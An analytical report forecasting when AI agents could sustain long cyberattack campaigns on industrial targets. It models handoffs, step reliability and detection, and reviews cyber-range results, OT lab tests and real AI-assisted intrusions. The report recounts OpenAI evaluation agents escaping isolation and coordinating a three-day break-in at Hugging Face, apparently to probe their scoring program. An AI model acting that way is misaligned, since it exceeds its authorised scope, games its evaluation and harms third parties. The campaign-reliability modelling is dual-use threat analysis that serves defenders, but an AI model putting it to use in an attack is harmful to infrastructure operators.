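Suppose a campaign would take people 10,000 hours of work in total (L), including a 400-hour chain of steps that must be done in order (C), and that agents work five times as fast as people. Ten agents would need at least 200 hours to do all the work. Twenty-five agents would need at least 80 hours, and adding more would save nothing because the chain of steps alone takes 80 hours. Simply dividing the total work among 1,000 agents would give an estimate of two hours, because it ignores that chain.

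A long critical path does not necessarily require a long task horizon. A hundred ten-hour steps, each dependent on the one before, take 1,000 hours. An agent that can handle ten hours of work could still complete them one at a time, provided it starts each step with everything it needs from the earlier ones.

### What has to carry over

Most obviously, later steps need knowledge of the target, as the failed connections to motor drives at the smaller Polish heating plant suggest.

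Later steps also depend on earlier choices. An intruder who changed a setting in May might have to remember it in October to understand why a machine now behaves differently. A successor who doesn't know the reasons for a choice may also undo it.

The work also has to be consistent. If one intruder logs in only during business hours to look like staff, another who logs in at three in the morning undoes that precaution.

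People keep much of what they know about a campaign in their heads and fill the gaps by talking to colleagues. A language model can use only the text in front of it, and only a limited amount at once. When a job exceeds that limit, the usual solution is to replace older text with a summary or start a new agent with a written note. Splitting a campaign among agents therefore works only if notes can record what the next agent needs.

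### What survives in a note

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. Each world's rules fit into 300 characters. A model given the rules reached the goal in 96% of attempts, compared with less than 1% without them. Liu then compared a single agent that played a world eight times and kept its whole history to a chain of eight agents that played once each. Each agent after the first received only a 300-character note from the previous one.

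All six models learned less when a chain of agents passed notes than when a single agent kept its history. After eight attempts, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after two and a half to four. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the six, reached the goal in 82% of the last four attempts as a single agent and in 65% as a chain.

Most of the loss for the two strongest models came from writing summaries of summaries. On the worlds where each model lost most, new agents that received the full record of earlier attempts did about as well as an agent that had made those attempts itself. Letting the writer of each note read the full record, while keeping the 300-character limit, recovered 82% of the loss for Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model. Telling the writers to revise the inherited note or to keep a list of confirmed and open points helped very little.

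Liu attributes the loss to the note-writing agents' incomplete understanding. When a rule takes several attempts to work out, the agents at first have only puzzling observations. No single agent in the chain has seen enough to know which observations matter, so they drop out of the notes. Settled conclusions survive much better. When one note stated a fact correctly, the next note also did so almost nine times in ten.

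An attacker's notes would probably show the same split. One agent can pass another a conclusion, such as a list of machines or a diagram of the plant, with little loss, but a half-formed suspicion about why a pump behaves oddly is more likely to disappear. Software can log everything an agent does, and keeping that full record would help. But Liu's records covered eight short games, while months of work would produce far more text than a model can read at once. An agent could search that text only if it knew what to look for. The worlds are also artificial, and Liu does not claim the loss would be the same size in real work.

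KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted agents at 181 points in 75 programming tasks on real software and had other agents take over. Successors that received the full log of earlier work needed 57 to 59% fewer interactions than those that saw only the files, and successors with written notes needed 20 to 46% fewer. The gains in tasks solved were smaller. Notes raised the success rate by 1 to 11 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only one of the three successor models.

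In those experiments, notes mostly saved the successor from repeating work and did much less to help it finish tasks it would otherwise have failed. The models were fairly small and anyone can download them, so the leading models may use notes better. Repeating work would also hurt an intruder more than a programmer, because every extra look around a victim's network gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

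### Whether agents need a campaign-length horizon

A team can spend 10,000 hours on a campaign without any member doing a 10,000-hour task. If people can divide the work, agents may be able to do the same, or people may divide it for them. An agent would then need a horizon only as long as the longest piece it receives.

Cotra argues that longer software projects are easier to divide among workers. An hour spent debugging one failing test is nearly impossible to share, because every action depends on the one before. A month-long project usually breaks into parts that several people can build at once, and work that takes years almost always does. She suspects that many projects of this size are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. In the extreme version of her argument, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing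 and others doing the parts. If agents needed a horizon of 80 hours instead of 10,000, they would need about seven fewer doublings.

Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that their written plans don't capture. She suggests that dividing a six-month project precisely enough for people without that understanding to do the parts might take two months. An agent would then need a two-month horizon instead of a six-month one, which saves only 1.6 doublings. The two months are illustrative, but in her example the horizon an agent needs depends on how long it takes to divide the work.

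Rejoining the pieces can be just as hard. A program may pass its own tests and still depend on a wrong assumption about equipment that a different agent studied. Someone has to understand both pieces well enough to notice the conflict. Without human help, agents therefore need a horizon as long as the longest piece that cannot be split or the task of dividing and rejoining the rest, whichever is longer.

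If people divide the campaign into pieces and put the results together, the agents only need to be able to handle the longest piece. But the people's workload may shrink slowly. METR expects that when an agent needs half as many interventions, it will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take longer.

The best evidence that agents can handle very large projects comes from software that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two programming projects that would take people three to 30 years. Agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them. A person spent an hour or two writing guidance and occasionally reminded the agents of their priorities. The post estimates that the 50% horizon on such tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite.

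The agents managed this by writing tests and correcting their work until it passed, so a bad decision rarely ruined the project. The post puts the 90% horizon on the same kind of task far lower, at hours or days. An attacker who writes a program and tests it on their own equipment has some of these advantages, at least where a test is easy to repeat. An attacker working inside a running plant has few of them. The argument from division is therefore stronger for preparation than for the intrusion or the attack itself.

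Cotra also reports a colleague's proposal to measure a task by the calendar time a large team of people would need. This is close to the length of the critical path plus the time spent on coordination. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, a team needs roughly as long as one person, so METR's results would hardly change. For longer tasks, the two measures differ. Horizons measured in one person's hours could then start to grow faster simply because longer work is easier to divide. A comparison between such a horizon and a campaign would be fair only if both were measured the same way.

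### Thirty steps in a row

Dividing a campaign into short steps makes each step easier but leaves many places to fail. If a campaign has n necessary steps and an agent succeeds at each with probability p, the chance that every step succeeds is:

pⁿ

If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of 30 steps, its chance of completing all of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. To reach 50% overall, it would need a 97.7% chance at each step, and to reach 80% it would need 99.3%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even at 99% per step, the overall chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

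The steps' probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent. Ududec's *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* defines each probability as the chance of doing a step well enough, given that the earlier steps went well enough. If a careless early step makes a later one harder, the later step's probability already includes that effect.

Retries change the result dramatically. If the agent may try each step r more times at no cost, and each try has the same chance of success whatever happened before, the overall chance becomes:

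(1 − (1 − p)^(r+1))ⁿ

If a step succeeds 90% of the time, allowing one retry raises its success rate to 99%, because both tries fail only once in a hundred times. A sequence of thirty such steps then succeeds 74% of the time, or 97% with two retries per step.

That improvement depends on the agent noticing the failure and on the second try being independent of the first, and neither is guaranteed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in one collection of 2,518 runs, agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Agents also tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites METR data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs on a task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

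Suppose that half of the 10% failure rate comes from steps the agent can never do. One retry per step then raises the chance of completing all 30 steps to only 20% instead of 74%, and unlimited retries raise it to 21%. A different model, or a person, might help more than another attempt by the same agent.

The 90% is an assumption, and a measured horizon cannot replace it. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offered a way to replace it by assuming a constant risk of failure, but Ord abandoned that rule in February 2026, concluding that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that horizon curves cannot establish a falling risk either.

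Because some tasks are riskier than others, average success rates can make an agent seem less likely to fail as time passes, even if its risk within each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of failing in each hour of half the tasks and a 50% risk in each hour of the other half. Its average success rate is about 75% on one-hour tasks, 45% on ten-hour tasks and 41% on 20-hour tasks. The average levels off because the agent already fails almost all the risky tasks at ten hours, so making them longer barely lowers it. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao found no evidence in them that the risk declines, but the analysis relies on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from METR's data. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that has completed 20 steps of a campaign is any more likely to complete the next one.

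### When a failure can raise the alarm

In a test, a failed attempt usually costs only time and money. In a live network it may alert a defender, who can then remove the intruder. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign in this way. With one retry, the chance of completing a step is:

p + (1 − p)(1 − d)p

The table applies this to 30 steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and also gives the result for an attacker who retries each step until it succeeds or the defender reacts. It treats every try as independent of the earlier ones.

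| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | One retry per step | Unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 100% |
| 10% | 56% | 72% |
| 20% | 43% | 52% |
| 50% | 18% | 20% |
| 100% | 4% | 4% |

If half of all failures end the campaign, retries raise the overall chance of success from 4% to at most 20%. Better detection can therefore remove most of the benefit of retrying, even if it never stops a first attempt.

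Defenders cannot see every step. Suppose 20 of the 30 steps happen on the attacker's own premises, where the attacker can retry a failed step once without risking the campaign, and each failure in the other ten carries a 50% risk of ending it. The campaign's overall chance of success is then 46%. This is another reason the division between preparation and live work matters more than the total number of steps.

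The value of d also depends on the victim and on what a failure looks like. In the Triton case, for example, the first shutdown was mistaken for an ordinary fault. Discovery also doesn't always end a campaign, as the two Ukrainian grid attacks showed.

An attacker who doesn't care which plant is hit can also retry the whole campaign somewhere else. With a 4% chance at each of 100 independent targets, the chance of at least one success is about 98%. Real targets are less independent, because many use the same equipment and a warning from one victim can protect the others. Even so, an unreliable agent could be useful to an opportunist long before it could reliably attack one particular power grid.

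## What agents have done in simulated networks and real intrusions

AI agents can now take over a simulated company network from start to finish without human help, and in July 2026 several hundred of them broke into a real company over three days. Agents have to chain many steps in these cases, which makes them closer to a whole attack campaign than the self-contained tasks used to measure time horizons. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly attributed a physical disruption at a working industrial site to an AI agent.

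### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI runs its longest tests in simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, and about 18 in the seven that failed.

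AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in three. With only ten attempts each, Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be luck. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that range before, so this result is better evidence of a real improvement.

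The formula for steps in a row gives a rough estimate of how reliable the agent had to be. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were necessary and equally hard, the agent would need a success rate of 96.3% per step to finish three times in ten, and 98.4% to finish six times in ten. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% would therefore double the completion rate. The steps were probably not equally hard. If they had been, the failed attempts in April would have ended after about 12 steps instead of 18, so the harder steps seem to come late.

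Both ranges are small and undefended, and each attempt starts after the attacker has gained access, so the 20 hours exclude choosing a target and breaking in. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a similar result in two exercises, one on a company network of about 20 machines. An attacking agent took over both networks when nobody defended them, and both exercises also began after an earlier breach. Cooling Tower is also limited, like any simulation, because its process behaves only as the designers expected a real one to.

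### A hardened network

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has much stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted route for the attacker to find. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. AISI told the agent to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave it no other guidance.

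On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both Astra models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the results as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, and adds that an infrastructure fault cut short one further run. Twelve successes in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, but luck can't explain the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol.

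GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably its fastest run, and says that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. These running times are machine hours, so they can't be compared with the 20 human hours for The Last Ones. The five months aren't a useful comparison either, because building a network is a different task from breaking into it.

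A configuration mistake by AISI gave the agents access to internal systems from the outset, although they had no login details. The runs therefore provide good evidence of what an agent can do once inside, but little about whether it can get in. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, which an attacker using the public versions would have to get around, and had turned off one Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation.

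Unlike a working company's network, this one also had no real users, cloud services or forgotten old systems. Some of these differences make the range harder to attack than a real network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many networks in use today.

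AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could all improve them. That is a fair description of the models' ability to solve this range, but they might do worse against a company that was watching for them.

The result is close to OpenAI's threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability in its own models. One way a model can reach this level is by devising and carrying out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. While GPT-6 Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI said after preliminary evaluations that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

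### Nobody answering the alarms

Zero Energy ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded when something looked wrong. An agent could fail and retry for 15 hours with no risk of being removed. In the earlier example of a 30-step campaign with unlimited retries, a 20% chance that each failure ends the campaign cut the chance of success from near certainty to 52%. Nobody has measured how likely a failure is to end an agent's campaign in a network that defenders are watching.

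Tests of single skills give some idea of how agents would cope. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, but the difference apparently didn't come from an improved ability to hide, which is the skill an agent would need most on a monitored network.

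Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the two groups may have meant different things by "hardened", and the configuration mistake made Zero Energy easier to enter. Haigh says that the results give no evidence that a model could evade "a capable security operations team".

AISI is developing ranges with active defences. The next version of Zero Energy will also have stronger isolation and separate tests that start outside and inside the network. Comparing the two should show how much of the difficulty comes from getting into the network.

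### Tests on industrial equipment

Booz Allen, a US government contractor, has tested agents against real control equipment. It used an isolated laboratory network in Virginia that stood in for a factory and had hundreds of devices, including controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight objectives they were tested on. The testers told them the boundaries of the network but gave them no engineering documents. In the last test, a model found the arm, took control of it and moved it.

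In one run, a model got from the outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Help Net Security says that a single run combined work that used to require several specialists and take days. If that means three people working three eight-hour days, it is 72 hours of labour. The 16 minutes cover only part of the work, so dividing 72 hours by 16 minutes, which gives 270, would not be a valid measure of the speed-up.

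People had to approve each physical action, so the models did not complete the attacks entirely alone. The models relied mostly on default passwords and the equipment's ordinary commands. Some obstacles blocked them, at least briefly. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor.

Moving an arm on command is much closer to interrupting a process than to manipulating one in a planned way, which Assante and Lee consider far harder. The arm in the laboratory test also responded at once, whereas an attacker trying to damage a boiler or a set of centrifuges might have to wait days to learn what a change had done.

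Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built a scaffold that let Claude imitate attackers so that defenders could practise against realistic attacks. They tried it on a model water treatment plant that combines computers with physical equipment. Anthropic reports PNNL's estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of multiple weeks. If the work would otherwise have taken one person three full-time weeks, or 120 hours, the agent was 40 times as fast.

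That ratio probably applies only to a small part of a campaign, because the researchers had decided what to imitate and had given Claude some ready-made tools. Reconstructing an attack is also easier than inventing one for an unfamiliar plant. The experiment still supports the expectation that agents will save the most time in preparation.

The security company Frenos tested attack planning separately from execution. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, it asked ten models to plan attacks on water and power systems and collected 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The rate was 36.2% for the best downloadable model from outside the United States and 5.2% for the best American downloadable model. An attacker who avoids commercial models for secrecy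 would therefore have a much worse planner.

Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. A planner that makes such mistakes needs a person to check its plans or a way to test them. Frenos also has a commercial interest in alarming results, and its figures are hard for others to check because it did not name the models.

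### Espionage with people in charge

Real intrusions face actual or potential defenders, but the public knows much less about how they were carried out. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's agent Claude Code against several technology companies and government agencies that September. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors the group. People did as little as 10 to 20% of the work, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025).

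The small share of the work left to people included most of the judgement. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that the model helped with reconnaissance, developing exploits, planning movement through networks and handling data, while people chose the targets, verified the results and made the key decisions. They needed to check its results because it sometimes reported weaknesses that did not exist or misdescribed the data it had found.

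With people doing 10 to 20% of the work, the operation could have been at most five to ten times as fast as an all-human one, even if the model had finished its part instantly. The percentage alone is not enough to calculate how many hours of human work the model replaced. If the operators worked 100 hours, a figure invented for illustration, the model did the equivalent of 400 to 900 hours.

Anthropic could see what its own model did but had a less complete view of what the operators did elsewhere, so the operators' share of the work may have been larger than 20%. The campaign aimed to steal information, so it did not test any of the work that an attack on a physical process requires.

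### Three days at Hugging Face

Irregular concluded in late 2025 that models still could not carry out intrusions fully autonomously. The models could usually produce the right command, but they lost track of the overall plan or what they had learned about a network, or failed to recover from dead ends. By summer 2026, that assessment was out of date for at least one kind of target.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks the attack's main purpose was to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

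No one was directing the attack. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. The company says GPT-6 Astra, which later solved Zero Energy, was not involved. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* seems to refer to this incident when it describes an autonomous swarm that kept up an intrusion for several days and crossed several security boundaries. According to the same post, an expert may need weeks or months of guided effort to complete an offensive operation.

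Seven hundred agents running for three full days would total 50,400 agent-hours. This is an upper limit, since few of them are likely to have worked throughout. It is also almost no guide to how much human labour the same work would have taken, because many agents may have tried the same thing and a team of people would have divided the work differently.

The incident is relevant to whether agents can divide a campaign among themselves. In Liu's experiments, chains of agents lost much of what they had learned because each could pass on only a short note. The agents in July shared a board with tens of thousands of entries, so they could read each other's discoveries directly instead of through a series of summaries. However, they had to maintain continuity for only three days, and Hugging Face runs computer services rather than industrial machinery.

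### A Mexican water utility

The best-documented case of AI-assisted attackers approaching an industrial system is an intrusion at a municipal water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. It took place in January 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. It was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations that lasted from December 2025 to February 2026. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign, and Dragos examined the part about the utility.

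The unknown attacker used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes Claude as the "primary technical executor". After a significant breach of the utility's business network, Claude identified part of the environment as connected to critical infrastructure, rated it a valuable target and looked for ways to reach the industrial systems. Jay Deen of Dragos told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the AI did this without any specific background on industrial systems.

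The attempt failed, and there is no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The attacker did not complete even the intrusion, which is the first stage in the two-stage model of industrial attacks. Claude developed no new exploit. It mainly saved the attacker time and supplied knowledge they may have lacked.

That help would have been less useful to an experienced industrial attacker, who could recognise a water utility's control interface without much difficulty, than to someone who had never seen one. A person or group was behind the campaign, so it is not evidence that an agent would run one alone. The campaign lasted three months, but that doesn't show how many hours the attackers worked.

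The cases compare as follows. The human times are estimates, and the elapsed times cover different portions of an attack.

| Case | Human time for the same work | Elapsed time | What people did | Distance from physical damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 20 hours | | Provided the starting access | No physical process |
| Cooling Tower | | | Provided the starting access | Simulated process |
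| Zero Energy | | Median of 15.4 or 42.6 hours | Set the goal | No physical process |
| Booz Allen's laboratory | Several specialists for days | 16 minutes to the control zone in one run | Set objectives and approved physical actions | Moved a real robotic arm |
| PNNL's water plant | Multiple weeks | 3 hours | Chose the task and supplied tools | Model plant |
| GTG-1002 | | | 10 to 20% of the work or more | Espionage only |
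| Hugging Face | | 3 days | Ran the evaluation, did not direct the attack | No industrial target |
| Mexican utility | | Part of a three-month campaign | Ran the campaign | No known access to control systems |

### What nobody has demonstrated

Help Net Security reports that in the six months to October 2026, attackers hit water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI.

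That is weak evidence that AI played no part. A command from an agent can look the same in a plant's logs as a command from a person. Investigators learned about Claude's role in Mexico because they recovered the campaign's own material, but after most attacks they have only what remains on the victim's machines.

Agents have not yet publicly achieved a planned physical effect at a working plant. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the few attacks that reach the machinery come from attackers who understood it well enough to break it. Researchers at Kaspersky describe many recent attempts as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". An agent with broad engineering knowledge could help such attackers. The Frenos plans and Booz Allen's tests make that plausible, but neither required an agent to predict how a large, running process would react.

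Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham called an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled", and that some of the department's services were still offline a week later. However, "AI-assisted" can describe anything from a better-written email to an agent that carries out most of the attack, and reports may have risen partly because victims have started looking for signs of AI.

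According to Epoch AI, sceptics reply that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected immediate disaster. It is less convincing as evidence about what these models can do, because the public versions have safeguards and the attackers who could do the most harm may have reasons to wait. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

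The longest of these operations that agents ran without human direction lasted about three days. None of these tests required an agent to stay hidden for months, notice that a password or controller had changed, and revise a plan it had made months earlier.

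## When the trend lines would meet

If agents' horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the rate in METR's November update, they will reach 1,000 hours of human work in early 2028 and 10,000 hours in early 2029. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they will reach those lengths in late 2029 and late 2031. Estimates of the work in a campaign differ by a factor of ten or more, but even a tenfold error moves the dates at the faster rate by only a year. For long campaigns, the dates depend more on whether the doubling time stays the same.

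### The formula and the dates it gives

The wait in months, T, is:

T = D × log₂(L/H)

If the present horizon (H) is 16 hours and the work (L) takes 160 hours, the horizon must double 3.3 times to match the length of the work. At a doubling time (D) of 3.6 months, that takes 12 months.

The table starts from a task horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The doubling times are METR's November figure (3.6 months), AISI's figure for METR's software tasks at 80% success (4.2 months), the Lyptus figure for cyber tasks (5.7 months) and METR's original trend (7 months). A person working full time does 160 hours in four weeks and 1,000 hours in about six months. The two longest durations, 10,000 and 64,000 hours, are the fellowship study's minimum for high-value targets and its estimate for SolarWinds.

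| Length of work | 3.6 months | 4.2 months | 5.7 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 12 (May 2027) | 14 (July 2027) | 19 (December 2027) | 23 (April 2028) |
| 1,000 hours | 21 (February 2028) | 25 (June 2028) | 34 (March 2029) | 42 (November 2029) |
| 10,000 hours | 33 (February 2029) | 39 (August 2029) | 53 (October 2030) | 65 (October 2031) |
| 64,000 hours | 43 (December 2029) | 50 (July 2030) | 68 (January 2032) | 84 (May 2033) |

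The roughly 40 hours reported in November would be a more recent starting point, but it comes from press accounts without a confidence interval. Using it would move every date in the 3.6-month column less than two months later and every date in the seven-month column only about three months earlier. Naam cites a similar estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Todd worked from Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities, so his estimate isn't a new measurement of time horizons.

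### Why L has to be in working hours

H is measured in hours of human work, so L must be too. At the fastest doubling time, the wait is 20 months for the lowest worked estimate of a nine-month campaign (780 hours of labour by a small part-time team) and 36 months for the highest (15,600 hours by a large team). Using the 6,570 clock hours in nine months would give 31 months regardless of team size.

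The error is larger for quiet intrusions. Five years of access, as in the Volt Typhoon case, is about 43,800 clock hours, and at that duration the trend lines would meet in 41 months. If the intruder spent one hour a week maintaining that access, the work would total 260 hours, and the lines would meet in 14 months.

A "month" can mean an amount of work or a length of calendar time. METR counts a one-month task as 167 working hours. An agent with a one-month horizon would need 3.2 more doublings to reach nine months of one person's full-time work and 6.5 to reach the larger team's 15,600 hours, although both campaigns last nine calendar months.

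Total labour is also the wrong value for L if agents can divide the campaign, because each agent then needs a horizon only as long as its longest piece. If L is 80 hours, as in the extreme version of Cotra's argument, the lines would meet in early 2027 at the fastest doubling time and in autumn 2027 at the slowest. Choosing 80 hours instead of 10,000 moves the dates more than any of the measurement errors below.

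### Which errors matter most

An error in L or H adds or removes the same number of doublings for work of any length. The table shows how far several changes would move every date in the first table.

| Change | Doublings added | Months at 3.6 | Months at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work is ten times longer | 3.3 | 12 | 23 |
| H is 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval for Mythos Preview | 0.9 | 3 | 6 |
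| H is 55 hours, the top of that interval | −1.8 | −6 | −12 |
| H is 3.2 hours, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks | 2.3 | 8 | 16 |
| H is 3.1 to 4 hours, for 80% success instead of 50% | 2.0 to 2.4 | 7 to 9 | 14 to 17 |
| H is 2 hours 13 minutes, for 50% success on OpenAI's own research tasks | 2.9 | 10 | 20 |
| H is 16 minutes, for 80% success on those tasks | 5.9 | 21 | 41 |

A tenfold error in L shifts the estimated date by only 3.3 doublings. METR used the same reasoning in 2025 when it forecast that, even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, agents would within a decade do many software tasks lasting days or weeks. The two rows for OpenAI's tasks slightly understate the delay, because those horizons date from October and the table starts in May.

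The choice of success rate can affect both the forecast date and whether a new model moves that date earlier or later. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 raised the best 50% horizon but had a shorter 80% horizon than OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to the post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Anyone updating this calculation that week would have moved the date when the trend lines meet earlier at the 50% success rate and later at 80%.

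Errors in the doubling time, D, matter more the longer the work is. Raising D from 3.6 to 7 months delays the date by 11 months for 160 hours of work and by 41 months for 64,000 hours. Raising it only to 4.2 months delays the 10,000-hour date by almost six months, as much as nearly tripling the work would. A better estimate of the growth rate is therefore most useful for forecasting long campaigns, while forecasts of short attacks benefit more from better measurements of the work and the present horizon.

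### What forecasters have published

In a 2025 paper, METR extrapolated the original trend and estimated that the horizon would reach 167 hours between late 2028 and early 2031. METR called the extrapolation naive because the growth rate could change and the tasks might not represent real work. So far the forecast looks too slow. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown from about one hour in February 2025 to eight hours by November 2026, but the reported figure is about 40 hours. Even at the seven-month rate, a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 would reach 167 hours in spring 2028, before METR's range begins.

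The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, erred in the opposite direction. According to Naam, it originally forecast that by late 2026 agents would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. The first prediction was well above the measured 40 hours.

The group has nevertheless brought its forecasts forward. In a November 2026 update, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, all its forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that can take over AI research, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had previously put his median at about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

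The update relies most on METR's study of Anthropic. The group reads that study as showing an AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. The horizons are therefore behind the scenario while the acceleration is ahead of it, and much of the disagreement about 2027 is over which deserves more weight. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

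None of these forecasts gives a horizon in hours, so they can't be placed in the table, but they are relevant to how long it stays valid. If an AI system took over AI research in 2027, there would be little reason to expect a doubling time measured in 2026 to hold in 2028, and most of the table's dates for 1,000 hours or more fall after that point.

### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its employees. Infobae reports that they concluded the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress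 on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

The calculation is based mainly on Anthropic's own index, which combines benchmark scores. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because METR also had the scores of unreleased models. Three of those models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

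Including the unreleased models makes a lasting change of slope more likely. With public models alone, as thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump worth one doubling would bring every date in the 3.6-month column forward by 3.6 months. A slope twice as steep would halve every wait, shortening the wait for 10,000 hours by almost 17 months.

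METR's best guess is that about 80% of Anthropic's current speed-up comes from the company's use of AI in its own research. If total speed has doubled, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that the company did not get the speed-up by increasing its training compute faster than before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

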